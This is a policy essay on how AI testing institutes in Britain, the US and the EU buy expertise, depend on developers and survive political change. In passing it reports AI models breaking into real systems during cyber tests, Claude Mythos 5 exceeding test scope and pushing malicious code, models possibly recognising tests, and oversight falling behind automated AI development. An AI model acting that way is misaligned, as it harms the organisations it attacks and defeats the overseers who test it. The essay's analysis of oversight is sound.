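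Institutes cannot arrange everything in advance. A framework agreement with biologists does not help if a new model turns out to be unexpectedly good at attacking power stations. No purchase guarantees access to an unreleased model if its developer can refuse. Software is the easiest need to meet in advance because institutes can use what others give away, including the parts of its evaluation software that AISI released in June 2026.

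### Rules or the people who apply them?

Many officials think the skill of the people applying purchasing rules matters more than the rules themselves. A British government strategy argued in 2019 that the way officials interpreted the rules could hinder innovation more than the rules did. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) quotes that strategy and gives a good deal of evidence for its argument.

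The auditors reviewed their own earlier reports and interviewed senior officials and large suppliers. In five big digital programmes, they counted at least 29 years of delay in total and more than £3 billion of extra cost, 26% above the original forecasts. They blamed the government's poor record with such programmes partly on its weakness as an intelligent customer:

- Purchasing teams made most of the decisions, often without technical experts. They sometimes removed requirements that the experts considered essential and counted the removal as a saving.
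- Officials played down technical risks to get projects approved, then signed contracts before they understood what they needed.
- Departments put a lot of effort into awarding contracts and too little into managing them afterwards.
- Only 15 people managed the government's relations with its 19 largest digital suppliers, and the auditors saw no formal assessment of the purchasing skills that government needed.

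Digital leaders told the auditors that purchasing teams often advised them not to talk to suppliers before a formal competition, saying it was too risky. The auditors thought such talks would have been legal in many cases. They expected the new Act's provisions for early discussions to make little practical difference without detailed guidance and a change of culture.

Like the NHS contracts, the Green Homes Grant, a voucher scheme for home insulation and heating, shows that an unskilled buyer can also go wrong by moving fast. The Treasury set deadlines that left the business department 12 weeks to design and launch the scheme. To save time, the department used a framework and accepted its standard cost-plus terms, which gave the supplier no financial reason to process applications promptly. No bidder thought the full computer system could be ready for the launch, and it was still incomplete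 when the scheme closed.

The audit covers large programmes that change how departments work, so its figures for cost and delay are a poor guide to AISI's contracts, most of which are small. Its findings on skill apply more directly. Someone at CAISI knew to request a hosting service whose capacity could rise and fall with use, an idea Jez Humble struggled to explain to an officer who thought of buying capacity as like buying sandbags.

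Even skilled buyers at NIST, however, would have needed the approvals that the executive order demanded, and an institute as small as CAISSI cannot spare many testers to write specifications and answer bidders' questions. Supporters of reform can also argue that if only experts can use the rules quickly, the rules are too complicated. Their case is stronger in the United States, where a simplified purchase still took 134 days, than in Britain, where AISI has found several faster routes under ordinary law.

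On balance, purchasing rules are an obstacle that a prepared institute can mostly work around. This supports the in-house view, because preparation takes staff who know what testing requires. It is little evidence for the wrong-comparison view, since NIST is a measurement laboratory and still had to hold the slow tender. Private testers have an advantage because they can hire a biologist or rent more computers without advertising the work or allowing time for losing bidders to complain. But they would have to get unreleased models from the same developers, and no change in purchasing law would make that easier.

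## Can an institute check companies it depends on?

A testing institute gets unreleased models from the developers it is supposed to check, and it often relies on outside firms to write tests or supply computers. This creates a risk of outsourcing dependence, where a public body can no longer do a task or judge the work without its suppliers. Hiring contractors doesn't have to cause this. The civil servants who rebuilt the NHS Spine used outside programmers for most of the development and still understood what they were getting. But the US aviation regulator and the British Post Office each relied on a company's claims about its own product, with terrible results.

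### How dependence can distort a finding

Contractors who write and run tests can make honest mistakes that nobody at the institute can spot. Even a leading developer can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic did not find one of the break-ins, from January 2026, until August. A contractor may also have a commercial reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell its next test to the developer whose model it is judging.

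Developers control what testers see and when they see it. A developer could give testers too little time, or supply a version that differs from the one it later releases. Because closed models run on the developer's own servers, the developer could also read the testers' questions and train the model to refuse those specific questions, which would look like a general improvement in its safeguards. An institute is more likely to face milder pressure, since wanting early access to the next model gives it a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

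Firms that supply computing power can affect an institute's results without changing its tests. AI agents do worse on small computing budgets, so a supplier that limits access to its chips could make a dangerous model look safe. Some suppliers also have a stake in the results. Google rents out computers and develops frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. If a cloud company's staff could read an institute's secret test questions, their colleagues could train models on them. An institute can depend less on a supplier by switching to another or, as AISI does, by using public supercomputers, but it has no alternative source for a model that only one company has.

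### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA had good reasons to delegate, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could never afford to employ them all. Then two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

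In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which made a false activation far more dangerous. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about this change, but that key certification engineers had not, nor had the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

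Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's share came to include the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The FAA could have kept that assessment, but its engineers had little reason to, because Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor extension of an existing system.

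The FAA lost the ability to judge Boeing's work when it relied on Boeing's description of the aircraft to decide which parts to review itself. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

More engineers at the FAA would have helped, but they would still have needed accurate information from Boeing. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software.

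### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have, and the subpostmasters who ran most branches had to make up any shortfall. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases linked to the system. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

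The trouble began with the original contract, a private finance deal under which ICL, a computer company owned by Fujitsu, paid for Horizon's development and controlled its design. Former Post Office staff told the public inquiry into the scandal that ICL had resisted their attempts to examine how the system worked internally. Once Horizon was running, Fujitsu held the detailed record of each branch's transactions, so Post Office investigators had to ask the company for extracts. The contract limited how many they could have each year without paying extra.

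The Post Office could not judge Horizon's reliability independently because it had accepted a system whose design and records it could not examine. When a branch's money did not match Horizon's figures, investigators needed help from Fujitsu, which supplied the system, to tell theft from a bug. Fujitsu had the most to lose if the cause was a bug. The Post Office also used a Fujitsu engineer as its expert witness in court.

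Ignorance can explain the Post Office's conduct only in the earlier years. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that this engineer had failed to tell courts about known bugs. That same month Second Sight, a firm of investigators hired by the Post Office, reported defects in Horizon. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and kept defending the system in court until 2019. It had a strong motive to believe in Horizon because it could not run its branches without it. In 2025 the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run the system.

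An AI testing institute could be in the same position as the investigators if a model's behaviour changed and only the developer had the records that would explain why, though the institute would not prosecute anyone based on a faulty evaluation.

### The EU AI Office's outside evaluators

The EU AI Office is better protected against uncooperative developers than the other institutes are, because the Commission has been able to compel developers to cooperate since August 2026. The Office still needs people who can interpret what it obtains, and it has bought much of that expertise.

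The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice, divided the work into six contracts, or "lots". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they were worth €9.08 million in total. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of the first four, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two:

| Lot | Subject | Value |
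|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Risks to society; software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €2.28 million |

For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what thresholds to use. They then write new tests that only the Commission may use, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and draft a standard procedure and report template. On request, they attack models' safeguards or run studies with human participants. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

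The Office is therefore paying outsiders to help it decide what counts as dangerous and to measure the danger. Boeing had a similar influence over what the FAA looked at, but these contractors, unlike Boeing, did not build the product being checked. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won Lot 1. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the Office prepare its code of practice for developers, won the work on risks to society.

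Contractors that are independent of developers can still make the same mistakes as each other. SecureBio (2026) notes that it had already won a contract for biological tests from the American institute. Two governments that buy from the same small group of biologists may get similar questions with the same gaps. If both report that a model is safe, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

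The Office probably has enough staff to supervise the contracts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 people work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Six lots would need 12 specialists if each lot needed two who understood it thoroughly, so that the Office could cope when one left. Twelve is a guess at the minimum, and the unit's staff have much other work. The Office sought about 40 more contract staff for its enforcement team during 2027, if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

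Those specialists will matter most when a company challenges a decision. If the Commission restricts a model because it exceeded a contractor's danger threshold, the developer's lawyers will ask why the threshold was set at that level, and the Commission's case will be weak if its officials have to ask the contractor for the answer.

### Scale AI's chemistry test

Scale AI, which builds data and tests for AI developers and governments, worked with the American institute on DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem, the first test under their February 2025 research agreement, was released 20 months later, in October 2026.

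Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. The average score was roughly 50%, and the best was about 67%. According to FedScoop, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Somebody at CAISSI has to work out how worrying this result is. A model that gets 67% of the questions right may still be useless to a terrorist who cannot do the laboratory work, or the 33% it gets wrong may be the harmless questions. The result also depends on how experts rated the severity of each question. Unless CAISSI's own chemists have checked a sample of those ratings, the institute cannot judge the test or defend the score.

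CAISSI did keep one important decision, since the government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that government must also analyse the results and decide what to do about them. This division of labour is sensible. Fenkell added that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. An institute with $10 million a year would be tempted to accept, but it would need another specialist to check each test it bought this way.

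Scale also has its own interests. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but the test is useful only while its questions stay secret, which depends on how well Scale keeps them from its customers and owners. Since CAISSI no longer publishes its research, outsiders must rely mostly on Scale's account of a test whose questions they cannot see.

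### What voluntary access gives AISI

AISI writes many of its own tests, so it depends less on contractors than the EU AI Office does. Its main weakness is that it cannot make a developer hand over a model, though early access has worked well for most of AISI's short life. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026.

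In September 2026 AISI lost access to leading developers' new models for a reason that had little to do with its relations with companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, which is a serious delay when models are improving so quickly, and the next delay could be longer.

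*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

A legal power would help AISI, but less than it would help an American institute. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, which would give companies a reason to cooperate. But Parliament could not easily force a company to show AISI a model before launching it in America, especially if the White House objected.

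Depending on companies' goodwill does not seem to have made AISI reluctant to criticise them. Its testers recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star. In August 2026 it published an embarrassing account of Claude Mythos 5, the model at the centre of its July testing incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Still, nobody outside AISI can see any criticisms it has softened or kept private, so its published record can't settle whether it holds back.

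The same incident shows why AISI needs to know more about training. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either their training had improved, which would be reassuring, or they had recognised that they were in a test, which would be alarming. Knowing what Anthropic changed in training would help to tell which explanation is right, but Anthropic has that information and AISI apparently does not. Like the Post Office's investigators, AISI's testers may have to ask the company to explain what they find.

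### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators sometimes see more of a company than AISI does. In 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews are a good test of whether a private body can check a developer that controls what the body can see.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised this rating from "very low". The report supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably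 stop many kinds of harm. But it also says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR published its review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is much less reassuring than "low" suggests, because models are becoming more capable every few months.

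The three reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report but saw no other evidence. The public version left out some examples that made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR could correct that impression, but it could not show the public all the evidence for the correction.

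Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But a veto can mislead the public even if companies seldom use it. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies blocked two of those three. The public would see one unfavourable review out of eight and think the industry safer than METR did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot study of four developers, had a similar weakness, since companies could leave quietly and METR avoided comparing them.

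The terms have since improved. For a November review of the risk that AI might speed up its own development, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and a private version of its report. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could say whether it had and whether the redactions mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had gone further in May, when it said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, so a private evaluator can evidently contradict a company and be invited back.

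*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank with its supervisors, however, Anthropic could tell the evaluators to leave.

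Even a fully independent evaluator would be limited in what it could verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. An accountant can check whether a company has the money it reports, but there is no settled method for checking whether a model would try to escape human control. METR therefore had to use its judgement, and a public institute would have to do the same.

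### Why institutes should still hire outsiders

Some expertise is too rare or too seldom needed to justify a permanent job. An institute may need a specialist in nerve agents for six weeks and then not again for a year. The EU's on-demand contracts also let the AI Office do more testing when several models appear at once, without keeping enough permanent staff for the busiest month.

Outsiders can also catch an institute's mistakes. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025) records a contract for an outside review of how AISI assesses risk. The contract cost about £64,000, less than a year's salary for most of AISI's testers. At Anthropic, staff discovered the fourth break-in only because they were gathering records to share with METR, and the company then searched about 481 million records for other break-ins. The prospect of outside review had improved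 the company's own checking before METR read any of the records.

Having several testers helps more when they work differently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two testers has a 20% chance of missing a danger. The chance that both miss it is 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if both use the same faulty set of questions. An institute should therefore sometimes pay for a second test that is very different from the first. A contractor can often provide one better than colleagues who share the institute's habits.

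### What an institute has to keep

To remain an intelligent customer, an institute needs enough of its own people, and enough access, to do four things:

1. **Choose what to test** and what result would count as dangerous.
2. **Repeat some of the tests**, including those a contractor designed.
3. **Read the original records**, instead of relying on a company's summary.
4. **Report what it finds** without asking a company's permission.

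The table applies this minimum to the cases above, treating METR as if it were the institute.

| Case | Choose | Repeat | Read records | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and MCAS | Guided by Boeing's description | Yes, but did not see the need | In part | Yes |
| Post Office and Horizon | Yes, but rarely suspected bugs | No | Only through Fujitsu | Yes, but kept defending Horizon |
| EU AI Office | Together with contractors | Yes, if its staff have the skills | Yes, it can demand them | Yes |
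| CAISSI and DualChem | Chose the subject | Unclear | Unclear | Has stopped publishing |
| AISI | Yes | Yes, while access lasts | Of its tests, but not of training | Yes, though it keeps much private |
| METR, October 2026 | No, reviewed Anthropic's argument | No | No, only a report | Only if Anthropic agreed |

The minimum would probably have exposed the danger of MCAS, because an FAA engineer who chose independently what to examine and read the flight-test records would have had a good chance of noticing the change. It would also have helped at the Post Office, but only until 2013, because after that the organisation had the warnings and did not want them. No amount of in-house capacity protects the public if an institute's leaders do not want to know about problems.

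The EU AI Office comes closest to meeting the minimum on paper, although it has had its powers for only four months. AISI has stronger evidence of skill but weaker rights. Each could fix its main weakness without building everything itself. The Office could make sure its own staff can rerun the contractors' tests, and AISI could obtain the right to access models and training information.

This supports the in-house view's claim that the state needs its own experts, but it does not show that they must do all the testing. METR's work gives some support to the private-testing view, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic after seeing material that AISI normally does not see. The FRONTIER Act would remove METR's greatest handicap by giving licensed verifiers a legal right to unredacted records. Officials would still have to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and the FAA could not make that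 distinction among engineers it had authorised itself. This evidence counts most against the wrong-comparison view, because the FAA, an inspectorate with an excellent long-term record, lost its ability to judge in much the same way as a careless software buyer.

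## Do technical teams in government last?

Even an institute that hires good testers, buys what it needs and makes its own judgements can lose its director or its right to publish when the government changes. Britain has changed prime minister six times since 2011, or about once every two and a half years. At that rate, supporters of a British testing institute would have to justify it to about four new prime ministers over ten years. On the reform-first view, such teams will not survive these changes, because they depend on exemptions that new leaders have no reason to keep. The best evidence for this view comes from three digital teams that the British and American governments founded between 2011 and 2014.

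### The Government Digital Service

The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011, the year it announced the end of the NHS programme. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, had reviewed the government's websites and recommended putting one central team in charge of them. GDS was part of the Cabinet Office, where Francis Maude was the minister. Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian, led GDS.

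GDS staff wrote much of their own software, including GOV.UK, which opened in October 2012 and replaced hundreds of government websites. But GDS got most of its power from a spending control. Departments needed the Cabinet Office's approval for technology spending above certain limits, and GDS's specialists examined their requests. If a department wanted another long contract with a large supplier, GDS could object and ask for something smaller, acting as an intelligent customer for the whole government. The National Audit Office's 2017 report *Digital transformation in government* gives GDS's own estimate that these controls saved £1.3 billion over five years.

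A veto over other departments' budgets works only while a senior minister will defend it against angry colleagues. Maude left the Cabinet Office after the May 2015 election. Bracken resigned that August, and several senior colleagues left around the same time. GDS lost influence even though the government promised it £450 million over four years that November. The auditors found in 2017 that GDS had struggled to redefine its role, and it was spending heavily on Verify, an online identity system that attracted far fewer users than forecast.

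In 2021 the government moved the spending controls from GDS to a new body, the Central Digital and Data Office. Ministers reversed this in January 2025 by merging the two bodies and the Incubator for AI into a larger GDS within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The next prime minister broke up that department 18 months later.

GDS has lasted 15 years, and people still use GOV.UK every day, but GDS had its full power for only about four of those years. A testing institute could decline in the same way, keeping its name, staff and budget while ministers stopped acting on its findings.

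### The US Digital Service and 18F

The repair of HealthCare.gov led the Obama administration to create the US Digital Service in August 2014. Mikey Dickerson, an engineer who had worked on the repair, ran it from the Executive Office of the President and sent small teams to help agencies with their worst technical problems. 18F, founded a few months earlier, worked more like a consultancy that other agencies paid to use. It was part of the General Services Administration, which provides buildings and services to the rest of the government. Both teams hired technologists on temporary appointments outside the normal competitive hiring process.

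The Digital Service helped the Department of Veterans Affairs rebuild its website and let veterans apply for health care online. The Digital Service and 18F together built Login.gov, a single account for many federal websites. They also helped the Internal Revenue Service create Direct File, which about 140,000 people used to file their taxes for free in a 2024 trial. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed managers who had used the two teams, most were satisfied. But 18F struggled to cover its costs, and an inspector general reported in 2016 that it had lost more than $31 million since its launch.

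Both teams survived the first Trump administration, so a change of party does not always destroy a team like this. Some of the new president's advisers found them useful. But on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump renamed the Digital Service as the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The new managers dismissed about 40 of the original staff in February. Another 21 resigned, saying they would not use their skills to compromise the government's core systems. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, which it described as non-critical, and laid off the whole team.

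Congress did not vote on either decision. It had never given the teams a permanent mission in law, so the officials who controlled them could change or end their work.

In all three cases, a sponsor who wanted something done quickly gave a team authority over other departments, permission to hire outside the rules, and protection from the officials whose work it disrupted. But the sponsor could not make a successor continue this support. Once the sponsor left, the team still had the enemies it had made, and many of its staff were on contracts that would soon expire. A successor could harm the team without being hostile to it. GDS lost influence mainly because nobody senior cared enough to defend it. The new administration took over the Digital Service because its place in the White House and its quick hiring made it so useful.

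### A laboratory that lasted

If patrons are so important, a technical body that outlived all of its patrons should have had some other protection. NIST, the American measurement laboratory to which CAISSI belongs, is a good test. Congress created it by law in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. A group of House members who asked for more money for NIST and its AI centre in April 2026 described it as a "trusted and impartial leader" for over a century, in a letter available as ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

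The National Bureau of Standards' worst political crisis began with a product test. In the early 1950s the Bureau found that AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to extend the life of car batteries, did nothing useful. The manufacturer complained to politicians. In 1953 the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, thought the Bureau had treated a small business unfairly and forced its director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks let Astin stay after scientists across the country protested and hundreds of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later confirmed that the Bureau's tests were sound, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

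Weeks had the legal power to demand Astin's resignation, but the Bureau's many supporters, whose careers and businesses depended on accurate measurement, helped Astin keep his job. It also helped that the Bureau had published results other scientists could check and employed enough people for a mass resignation to be a serious threat. A young institute with a few dozen staff and secret tests has none of these advantages.

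NIST's history also shows that exemptions can last. In 1988 it began an experiment in paying and promoting its staff outside the normal federal system. Congress had ordered the experiment for five years, then extended it, and made it permanent in 1996. NIST scientists still work under the resulting system. Unlike with 18F, Congress wrote this exemption into law, for a laboratory it already wanted to keep.

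### Three names and no permanent director

Being part of NIST has not protected the American testing institute nearly as well. The Biden administration opened it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a change of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. By October 2026 the name had changed again, to CAISSI, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

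Its leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, and removed Burns within days. Accounts of the removal differ. A Commerce official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in another direction, and Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing the paperwork for the job. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, described it as an ousting four days into Burns's tenure in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026). The Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that the White House had only then realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

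If the Post is right, the episode harmed future recruitment as well as removing one director. Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of frontier models has worked for one of a handful of companies. If an administration excludes former staff of any company it is quarrelling with, it will shrink an already tiny pool of candidates, and those who remain will wonder which company will be out of favour next year.

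Chris Fall took over, then resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November there was still no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST at the end of June, was doing both jobs.

Meanwhile, the centre's work had disappeared from public view. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury and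 two security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about the pause that month in his *CAISI Letter* (2026).

Khanna complained in August that CAISI had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That work would have embarrassed only Chinese companies, so protecting American companies from embarrassment can't be the whole reason for the pause. A general preference for secrecy explains it better. Secrecy still leaves the public with no way to check the centre's work, and it removes the kind of evidence that helped Astin.

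### Closer to the president

The White House's influence over the centre began well before the autumn. Reuters reported in October, citing The Information, that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had addressed the June letter to both men. Under the October plan, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described an informal reporting arrangement that had already begun.

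One reading is that the centre has lost its independence. Its staff now answer to people whose job is to advance the president's policies, and an informal arrangement leaves few records of who asked for what. Someone could tone down a worrying result before Congress or the public learned of it. Nobody has produced an example, but with no published reports, nobody outside government could find one.

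On the other reading, the centre had little independence to lose and may now gain some influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to the officials who make decisions about AI. The administration's framework for testing models before release gives the centre a role. Its testers' warnings are more useful if they reach someone who can act on them, which many accurate warnings about HealthCare.gov never did.

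The second reading would be more convincing if it were clear who is in charge. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. A tester with an alarming result might now have to take it to Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton. The same kind of confusion about who was in charge did great harm to HealthCare.gov.

AISI also moved closer to its head of government in 2026 and kept publishing, even about its own mistakes, so an institute can be close to power and still be open. The pause in CAISSI's reports is better evidence of lost independence than the change in its reporting lines. The case for the second reading would be much stronger if the reports resumed and included some unwelcome findings.

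### H.R. 9363

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, sponsored the bill. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre gets now, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for everything the bill asks the centre to do and proposed $100 million instead. He then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's Republican chairman supported some increase, and its senior Democrat would have voted for the full $100 million, as FedScoop reported.

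Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on "critical technical experts", the specialists the centre could hire on special terms. The cap may matter more than the money, because with $100 million and a low cap, the centre could buy a lot of computing power and outside tests but would have few people able to judge them.

The House does not seem to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, either on its own or as part of a larger law. If it lapses, a member of Congress would have to introduce it again.

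If it passed, a future Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the centre as easily as the General Services Administration closed 18F. But a law that only establishes an office would not have kept Burns in the job, filled the vacancy that Fall left or kept the reports public. To prevent such problems, Congress would have to set a fixed term for the director or require publication, and monitor whether officials complied.

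### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI has had steadier political support. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after the July 2024 election and gave it a four-year budget. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, and the AI minister now attends Cabinet. The institute advises Burnham, and one of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's AI adviser.

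The institute changed to keep this support. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, excluding bias and freedom of speech. Critics regretted the loss of that work, and the timing suggested that the government wanted to please the new American administration, which disliked the language of AI safety. Both countries' institutes dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other. But the British institute continued most of its earlier testing, which suggests that renaming an institute does much less harm than ordering it to stop publishing.

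AISI's leadership has also changed again. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons and became its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Leung also left the role of full-time AI adviser to the prime minister. Losing a founder from both jobs at once could have badly hurt a weaker body, as Bracken's departure hurt GDS. AISI had more than one senior person whom ministers trusted, and Leung still advises it.

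AISI has as little legal protection as GDS had, though. It is part of a government department, and no law requires it to exist. Ministers could close it, merge it or change its remit without asking Parliament, as Burnham showed when he moved it to another department. Kyle promised in November 2024 to turn it into an arm's-length body, which would run its own affairs at some distance from ministers, but this had not happened two years later.

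### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risk that companies will automate AI development. It covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones without human involvement. They wrote that companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, but they were "highly uncertain" about how far it would go.

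*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes the directors as telling Burnham that no known method makes a model consistently do what its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. As companies hand more of the development work to AI, it could accelerate while people become less able to monitor the systems doing it.

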